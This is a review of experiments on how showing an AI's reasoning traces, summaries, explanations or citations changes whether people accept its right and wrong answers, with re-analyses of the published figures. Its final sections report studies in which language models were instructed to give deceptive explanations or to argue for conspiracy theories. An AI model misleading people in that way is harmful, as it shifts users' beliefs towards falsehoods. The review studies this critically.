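Berger and colleagues applied this to ten datasets, with tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's initial judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time and incorrect advice 20% of the time. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. These people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any advice, even though the AI was usually more accurate than they were. A display that only made them more willing to accept advice would have improved many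 of their decisions, but it could harm people who already accept too much.

### Eight exam problems, five displays

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how several kinds of text affect readers who cannot easily check an answer themselves. They recruited people online and assigned about 25 to each of five groups. Each person judged an AI's answers to eight hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Four of the answers were correct and four were incorrect.

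For each problem, participants first said whether they knew how to solve it. Those who said they did chose their own answer before seeing the AI's. Everyone then saw the AI's answer and decided whether it was correct. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so they had a reason to look for errors. They also rated their trust and, if they had seen any explanatory text, said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

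The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's raw trace, and the third saw a summary of that trace, written by a separate model in under 250 words. The fourth read a post-hoc explanation from a model instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

The arguments against an answer could be rather speculative. For one integral, the AI correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument against it was that a sign error in one step would have given π²/4 + 2, another of the options. That doesn't show that the AI made the error, but the reader learns which step to check.

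Palod and colleagues measured *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Readers of the raw trace, for example, accepted 75 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so their false trust was 54 ÷ 129, or 41.9%. The share of wrong answers they accepted is a different measure, and was 54 out of 100. The d′ and c columns below are new calculations, not figures from the paper, and apply the formulas above to its pooled acceptance rates.

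| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Discrimination, d′ | Acceptance bias, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Explanation for the answer only | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
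| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

For the raw trace, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.54) is 0.10. d′ is their difference, 0.57, and c is half their sum with the sign reversed, −0.39.

All five groups were poor at the task. Even with a d′ of 0.57, a reader with no bias would judge only about 61% of answers correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. All five also leaned towards accepting the AI's answers, whereas people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were reluctant to take advice. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which people disagreed with the AI, and most of the exam participants had no answer of their own.

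False trust is easy to misread because it depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI had answered 90% of the problems correctly and trace readers had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they actually did, their false trust would have dropped from 41.9% to about 7%, even though their ability to spot a wrong answer would not have changed.

### Two claims the figures do not support

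In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw raw traces accepted more answers than people who saw only the answer (64.5% compared with 57.3%), but the whole increase came from right answers. The two groups accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 54.0% and 54.2%. The researchers nonetheless conclude that raw traces are persuasive without being informative, and write that traces made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. That description better fits the explanation that argued only for the answer, which came with higher acceptance of both.

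The summary led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, although Palod and colleagues also write that only the arguments for and against did so. With the summary, acceptance of right answers was 5.6 points higher than with the answer alone, and acceptance of wrong answers was 3.2 points lower. The raw trace also improved both, though its improvement on wrong answers was a negligible 0.2 points. All four kinds of text, not just the arguments for and against, reduced false trust below the answer-only level.

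The calculation suggests instead that raw traces and two-sided arguments differed mainly in their effect on acceptance bias. Discrimination was almost the same with both, and both groups judged about 60% of answers correctly. Two-sided arguments left acceptance bias almost where it was with the answer alone, while raw traces made readers more willing to accept. That is undesirable when the AI is wrong half the time, which is still a reason to prefer two-sided arguments, but trace readers would have done better than the other group if the AI had usually been right.

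### How much the study can show

None of these differences is well established. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±10 percentage points, or about ±14 points for a difference between two groups. Compared with the answer-only group, people who saw the raw trace or the one-sided explanation accepted right answers about 14 points more often. These are the two clearest changes, and both only just exceed their margins.

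The study found no sign that raw traces made people accept more wrong answers, but it could easily have missed a rise of ten points. Each d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.36, so the trace's advantage of 0.41 over the answer alone could be due to chance.

These margins are too narrow because they treat every judgment as independent. Each person made eight judgments, and some people accept answers more readily than others. Four of the eight problems were also the same for everybody, so half of the judgments about wrong answers concerned just two problems. If a trace made the error in one of them obvious, that alone could have noticeably changed the result. Pooling people with different thresholds also tends to make d′ look smaller than it is for a typical individual. Calculating d′ for each person would hardly help, because four right and four wrong answers are too few.

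Palod and colleagues also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. In it, overall accuracy was higher with the two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). Their simpler comparison gives an advantage of 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The regression's interval is narrower than a model of this kind could produce from the 192 judgments in each of these two groups, so the simpler comparison seems safer to rely on. Neither analysis showed a clear difference between two-sided arguments and raw traces.

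The study dates from May 2026, so its model is older than the ones most people now use. A current model would probably get far fewer of these problems wrong, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot. The researchers generated the summaries with their own prompt, and a company's summaries could be more or less useful.

### Familiar problems and helpful explanations

The effect of the text seemed to depend on how well participants knew the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgments first, then false trust.

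| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer immediately | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Raw trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Explanation for the answer only | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
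| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

People who knew the answer were 80% accurate without any text, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own, and no display improved on that. Everyone else did slightly worse than chance when they saw only the answer, and was more accurate with every kind of text. The two-sided arguments did best among people who might have solved the problem with more time. Among those who could not solve it, accuracy was highest and false trust lowest with the raw trace.

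Designing a product around these rankings would be unwise because some of the groups are tiny. The 61.5% figure, for example, is what eight correct judgments out of 13 would give. The general pattern, that explanatory text helps people less when they can already check the answer, is more believable.

Participants' opinions of the text were a poor guide to its value. They said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided arguments, 64.0% for the summary and 56.5% for the raw trace. Yet the raw trace was the only text the answering model produced while working towards its answer, while a model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards to defend that answer.

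The contrast within the raw trace group is even more striking. The published percentages make it possible to work out the underlying counts.

| Reader's view of the raw trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 55.8% |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 66.7% |

When readers found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When they did not find it helpful, they rejected most of the wrong answers but also almost half of the right ones.

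This does not show that people became careless because they felt helped. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called the trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. Some traces may also have been obviously muddled, which would make them unpleasant to read but useful as a warning. In either case, a company that kept only the traces its users rated helpful might remove the ones that had alerted them to errors.

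## What experiments found when people were shown an AI's reasoning

Even before AIs displayed their thinking, there was a worry that explanations make people agree with an AI without making them better judges of it. Many early experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would have raised their scores. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore ran their own studies with an AI about as accurate as its users. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic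 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no significant improvement over showing how confident the AI was. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy was almost unchanged.

### When the user knows something the AI does not

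The explanations in those studies were mostly highlighted words and short arguments. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing a language model's streamed reasoning makes people more or less likely to use information that only they have.

The 752 online participants played hiring managers. Each studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 new candidates, first alone and again after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit. This rating counted most in the formula that determined the right answer, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

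One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". The other two groups saw reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers had condensed to resemble the displays in commercial products. One of these groups saw a brief version with one line of reasoning leading to the recommendation, and the other saw an extensive version with three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
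|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra rating for the user | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The rise from 88.7% to 90.0% was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), but the other differences from the group without reasoning were. All these differences are small, since four extra percentage points of agreement is less than one decision in 20.

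When participants and the AI had the same information, the AI was the better judge, so following it more often modestly improved accuracy. This makes the bottom row of the table harder to interpret, because it shows each group's gain, which is its accuracy on the last 20 candidates minus its accuracy on the first 20. Reasoning had already raised accuracy on the first 20, so the gain would have shrunk even if all three groups had done equally well on the last 20. Any loss on the last 20 must therefore be smaller than the 3.2-point difference in gain between the extensive group and the group without reasoning, and 3.2 points is only about two thirds of one decision.

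The agreement figures are better evidence that displayed reasoning leads people to give less weight to what they know. Once participants had the extra rating, agreement with the AI fell by 11.5 points in the group that saw no reasoning, but by only about nine points in the two groups that saw it. People who had seen reasoning adjusted less for the information the AI lacked, even though they knew it was missing and had already committed to their own decision.

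The length of the reasoning made no clear difference. The text appeared at 20 words per second, roughly five times most people's reading speed, so participants may have responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its content. Chen and colleagues also caution that real decisions rarely follow a formula. A doctor might trust private knowledge more than these participants did, or might find reasoning in medical language more persuasive.

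### More trust and enjoyment, but no better scores

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) used ten LSAT-style logic problems because weighing two or three ratings requires little reasoning. The 559 participants worked beside an AI chat window and had to consult the AI at least once per problem. One group received only the AI's answers. Another watched the raw trace first and then had to press a button to see the answer, which was meant to encourage them to think for themselves. The third saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI scored five out of ten, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about five.

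| | Answer only | Raw trace first | Summary with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The cleanest comparison is between people who saw the summary and people who saw only the answer, because both groups used GPT-5. Those who saw the summary trusted the AI more and found it more interesting to use, but they solved almost exactly as many problems. They took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43, though they spent some of that time on extra questions about the reasoning.

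People who saw the raw trace solved an average of 0.7 fewer problems than the answer-only group. The difference is statistically reliable, but the trace may not have caused it. OpenAI does not expose GPT-5's raw trace, so the raw-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, instead. Fernandes and colleagues selected problems on which the two models scored equally, but participants could ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have handled those better.

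In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, and their confidence in individual answers did not differ significantly. The raw-trace group overestimated itself most because it solved fewer problems, and reading the trace evidently did not alert people that they were doing worse. These results suggest a slightly different interpretation from the researchers' own, which is that traces inflate people's confidence in their performance. In all three groups, people were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

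Enjoyment was a better predictor than trust of how much people overestimated their scores. People who liked the interaction more tended to overestimate more, even after the researchers accounted for trust. This is a correlation, and people may have enjoyed the interaction more because they felt they were doing well.

Participants' written comments help explain why the reasoning did not improve scores. About 35% of the raw-trace group and 28% of the summary group described the AI as their main source of answers. Only 21% and 29%, respectively, described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the AI's reasoning. Some found the raw trace too long to read properly, and one participant said they had asked the model to "dumb it down".

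### Explanations, sources and visible faults

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, counted agreement with right and wrong answers separately rather than relying only on total scores. They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought that its responses described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. The paper itself uses "explanation" to mean a justification.

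In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. For wrong answers, the researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the answer was correct. The last column below is a new calculation from the published figures.

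| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without any supporting text, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Averaged over the displays with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement by about nine points when Theta was right and about seven when it was wrong. Explanations therefore mainly made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether or not it was right.

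Sources alone had a more useful effect, raising agreement with right answers by six points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by ten. These sources were real pages and mostly accurate, which is not true of every source an AI cites. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for those who had sources but didn't open them. Part of that gap may be because more careful people are more likely to click.

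Some explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. Theta answered, for instance, that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer and 83.3% when it did not. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions could account for part of the difference.

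A contradiction is a good warning only if faulty reasoning tends to accompany wrong answers. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants each put six factual questions to an AI that always gave the right answer, but half of its rationales contained a planted flaw. One rationale placed Miami in California but still concluded, correctly, that it is not on the West Coast. Participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. It is sensible to doubt an answer because its argument is bad, but here doing so led people to reject more correct answers. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment cannot show whether reading a rationale helps people catch the AI's errors.

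Sun and colleagues also added a sentence expressing confidence or doubt to the end of some rationales. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the rationale ended confidently, 91% when the ending expressed neither confidence nor doubt, and 84% when it expressed doubt. This 12-point range is larger than the eight-point effect of a factual or logical flaw, even though the added sentence contained no information about whether the answer was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had earlier varied the correctness and tone of displayed reasoning.

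The third factor was timing. One group saw the rationale immediately, another after a short delay, and a third only if they pressed a button. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of answers respectively, but the differences were not significant. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. Sun and colleagues also write that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale, but their experiment had no condition without a rationale.

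### Finding the faulty step

The results of a 50-person study, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), are considerably more favorable to reasoning traces than September 2026 reports based on it suggest. Those reports said that traces do not help people evaluate an AI's output.

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats that researchers use to prompt language models. The formats were a direct answer, a step-by-step trace, a trace chosen by majority vote among several attempts, a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a general template applied to the problem. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the traces. Participants recruited in university classes looked for the error.

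| Format | Located the planted error | Reported an error in a correct trace | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority vote among traces | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

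The plain trace did best on both tests of error detection, and participants rated it easiest to understand. The study's criticism applies to formats that add structure. With the most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, people found errors much less often than with the plain trace and raised more false alarms. Participants voted the series of subproblems the best format for locating errors, although it produced the highest rate of false alarms.

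The ranking of formats by false alarms is unreliable. The percentages are consistent with two false alarms in 26 judgments for the plain trace and five in 24 for the subproblems, so the best and worst formats differ by only three false alarms. The differences in locating errors are larger, but the design may have made that task easier than it would be in practice. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could find an error by comparing versions. The traces also averaged only about four steps, and participants knew to look for mistakes.

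The study also does not establish how much a trace helps compared with having none. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a direct answer contains few steps in which to locate an error, so the 60.0% for direct answers is not a fair baseline. Participants were looking for a bad step rather than deciding whether to accept an answer.

### Why the findings differ

Some of these results seem to conflict. Plain traces helped participants find errors in Lim and colleagues' study, but the group shown raw traces scored worst in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment. The table compares the main designs and adds the exam-problem experiment from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

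| Study | Text that people saw | When they saw it | How often the AI was right | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Condensed reasoning, brief or extensive | After making a first decision | More often than people with the same information | The recommendation, against ratings and past cases |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Raw trace or summary | Raw trace before the answer, summary with it | About half the time | The logic, with effort |
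| Kim and colleagues | Explanation written to support the answer | With the answer | Half the time | Contradictions, and sources where provided |
| Sun and colleagues | Prepared rationale, sound or flawed | At once, after a delay or on request | Always | Facts they already knew |
| Lim and colleagues | Six formats of reasoning | With the answer | Always, before the researchers planted errors | Each of a few short steps |
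| Palod and colleagues | Raw trace, summary or arguments | With the answer | Half the time | Very little |

Much of the disagreement is probably because some readers could check what they read and others couldn't. A student can verify four lines of arithmetic, and in Lim and colleagues' study almost everyone found the error in a plain trace. Palod and colleagues' participants could check very little, and they judged the answers poorly with every display.

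People who can check an AI's answers may still miss errors if the display discourages checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for judging an AI's answers about a document that participants could consult. An explanation from a language model, which also recommended a decision, made people rely on the AI more than the document alone did, and they missed errors as a result. Passages retrieved from the document made people rely on the AI less, though they tended somewhat to reject too many answers.

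Which of two displays helps people more can depend on how often the AI is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people answered more questions correctly with sources alone than with an explanation alone, but the AI, Theta, was wrong half the time. If people accepted a better AI's right and wrong answers at the same rates as Theta's, they would do better with the explanation than with sources once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. By the same calculation, they would do better with an explanation than with a bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 30% of the time. Most current models would exceed both thresholds on questions like these. The calculation assumes that people would notice a better AI's remaining errors as easily as they noticed Theta's, which may be optimistic.

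People may also adjust to an AI's error rate if they can learn it. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used assistants that were always, half the time or never right over 30 reasoning questions. A good record did not increase the influence of conversational assistants significantly more than that of static hints. This suggests that participants were learning how well the advice predicted the right answer, and that the conversation itself added little. Chen and colleagues gave their participants no feedback between decisions, so those participants could not learn this. A regular user of a product might learn to discount its reasoning on some topics, or might rarely find out which answers were wrong.

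It remains unclear whether raw traces or summaries serve readers better. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers of raw traces accepted more of the correct answers than readers of summaries. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, the summary group did better, but it also had a different model. Kim and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used prepared justifications, so their results apply most directly to post-hoc explanations. For a chat product that shows summaries, the closest evidence is Fernandes and colleagues' GPT-5 comparison, which found no effect on scores, and Chen and colleagues' study of condensed reasoning, which found small effects whose value depended on who had the better information.

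Only Sun and colleagues varied timing on its own, and their groups were small. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, the raw-trace group saw the reasoning before the answer and the summary group saw both together, so order could have contributed to the difference in scores. Chen and colleagues asked all participants to decide before seeing any advice, a common way to protect people's judgment, and still found that reasoning increased agreement.

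The same display can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Fernandes and colleagues' summaries raised trust and enjoyment but not scores. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the language model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on the model's text did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that participants had too little time to both learn the interface and edit the text.

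Accuracy is a better measure, but it can rise for more than one reason. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, one of the most favourable results for displayed reasoning. The explanations may well have taught people how to answer, but if the model was usually right, people could have gained as much by copying it. Bansal and colleagues had raised the same objection to the early experiments.

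## How displayed reasoning can persuade without being accurate

*Persuasion without information* is a rise in acceptance that is equal for right and wrong answers. If Δ(right) is the change in the share of right answers people accept once they see a display, and Δ(wrong) is the change for wrong answers, the definition is

Δ(right) = Δ(wrong) > 0

A displayed trace can change a reader's acceptance bias, or general willingness to accept answers, while doing little for discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The invented user showed this pattern by accepting ten more of the 50 right answers and ten more of the 50 wrong ones with a trace. Kim and colleagues' explanations came close to this, raising agreement almost as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

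A trace can persuade readers without helping them tell whether the answer is right. Even a true and faithful trace does this if readers respond to it just as they would to a trace behind a wrong answer. An unfaithful text can still help readers judge the answer, as with the highlights Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which looked worse when the answer was wrong.

### Reasons that say nothing

If the mere presence of a reason persuades people, a reason with no content should work too. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested this on 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university. An experimenter asked to go first, giving either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), or one that added nothing to the request ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to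 copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues called the empty reason "placebic", after the medical placebo. They suggested that people follow a habitual script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, until the favour requires enough effort to make them listen.

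Popular accounts often leave out the bottom row. The statistician Gelman (2024) pointed out in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* that, across both kinds of favour, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty one and 62.5% when given a real one. The 33-point difference for small favours comes from groups of 15 or 16 people and has a standard error of 14 points. Folkes (1985) ran similar experiments in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* and did not reproduce the effect. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. But Folkes used different wording, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

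*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty. The other ten saw placebic ones, such as a request to enter the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account".

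Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

With groups this small, a difference of four choices to none could be chance. The explanation for the salad gave an empty reason, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", but it also claimed that people would reach the best result with the recommended meal. The group without explanations apparently never saw that claim, and several people who saw the placebic version mentioned the better result when they explained their choice. Choosing the salad was also not clearly a mistake, because the mother wanted to avoid it only if that would not affect her diet too much.

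Citations may be a modern form of empty reason. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, found that people trusted a language model's answers more when they came with citations, even if the citations were random. Trust fell when people checked them. In Kim and colleagues' study, the sources were mostly accurate and helped people reject wrong answers. Citations can therefore inform as well as persuade, but readers can't tell whether a citation supports the answer without opening it.

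Empty explanations can also fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest with help from an AI. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Perhaps people can easily dismiss a weak argument about a song when they have just formed an opinion of it.

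Explanations that people find strange can lower their opinion of a system that works well. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier whose explanations either did or did not make sense to them. People who saw the less meaningful explanations underestimated the classifier's accuracy, although they could observe how often it was right. A messy raw trace could have the same effect.

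Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. The experiments by Kim, Palod and Fernandes and their colleagues all compared text with no text, so they can't separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of its presence. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by showing their comparison group a spinner. A stricter control would be a trace of the same length and style from a different problem.

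### Signs of effort and goodwill

A thought trace takes time to appear, and people may take the wait as a sign that the AI is working. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Watching AI Think*, using statements of intention that contained no reasoning about the user's problem. In the study, 234 people in three groups told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had upset them. GPT-4o wrote a short suggestion for each problem, following the same instructions in every group.

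In two of the groups, a pane showed the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before the reply. GPT-4o wrote this text as well, but the researchers had instructed it to describe the chatbot's values and intentions rather than its reply. One group read about emotional support and the other about expert guidance. A person who felt guilty about neglecting their parents, for example, read that the chatbot aimed to rely on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The chatbot then suggested setting aside time each week for calls or visits.

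| Average rating | No thinking shown | Supportive intentions | Expert intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

Compared with showing no thinking, showing supportive intentions significantly raised ratings of emotional responsiveness and warmth, and showing expert intentions raised ratings of understanding and trust. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), and neither did people's wish to use the chatbot again. Cox and colleagues nonetheless write that the displays shaped how competent the chatbot seemed, and some people did call the expert version competent in their comments.

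The rise in "understanding and trust" is less worrying than it sounds. Three of the four statements used to measure it are about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions, and only one is about trust. The displayed text usually restated the person's problem, which gave them some evidence that the chatbot had registered it.

Participants' comments suggest that the pause mattered too. One wrote that the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence", but the pane stayed up for five seconds whatever the problem. The group that saw no thinking apparently had no such pause, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the wait. The display also disappointed some people, who expected deep or personal advice after reading it and got a brief suggestion. One complained that "the effort displayed did not match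 the outcome".

The study shows that text without any reasoning can change how people see the system that advises them. It doesn't establish that text can persuade people without informing them, because the researchers couldn't score the suggestions as right or wrong.

Merely claiming effort seems to be less persuasive. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined that they were reporters choosing a headline and compared suggestions from language models. One type of suggestion began with a claim that the assistant had thought carefully, but gave no reasons. People ranked it as less trustworthy than suggestions with an explanation, even a deliberately false one. Some cited the claim to have "thought long and deeply" as a reason for distrust. People may be more impressed by watching a system apparently at work than by reading its claim to have worked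 hard.

### Deliberately false explanations

Sharma and colleagues created the false explanations by instructing the model to misstate why it had chosen a headline. When people ranked suggestions side by side, they placed those with false explanations below those with ordinary ones. When they rated each suggestion separately, trust did not differ significantly between any of the 11 explanation styles (p = 0.60) and averaged close to 4 out of 5. Chat products usually show one answer at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to normal use.

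Those ratings don't prove that people trusted every style equally, because most were near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences to appear. An explanation also counted as "honest" as long as the researchers had not asked the model to lie. They did not check whether these explanations matched how the model had chosen the headline, so people may have been comparing instructed lies with self-reports that were also unfaithful.

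Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how adding a false explanation to a false answer affects people's beliefs. Their 589 participants rated statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation. GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers used the factually correct opening to generate honest explanations and the incorrect one to generate deceptive explanations.

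For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. But explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support their conclusion.

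The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones. The shifts were larger, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it measures only how far people moved. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has much less room to move towards the truth than away from it, so larger shifts towards falsehood don't show that deceptive explanations are more convincing.

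GPT-3 is several generations old, but newer research points in a similar direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. They concluded that people are not inherently less susceptible to a misleading AI than to an informative one. However, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory, and later corrections could undo the effect of arguing for one.

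When Costello and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Much of its persuasiveness had apparently come from false claims. Checking the individual claims in displayed reasoning might therefore make it less persuasive when the answer is wrong, even if nobody checks whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached that answer.

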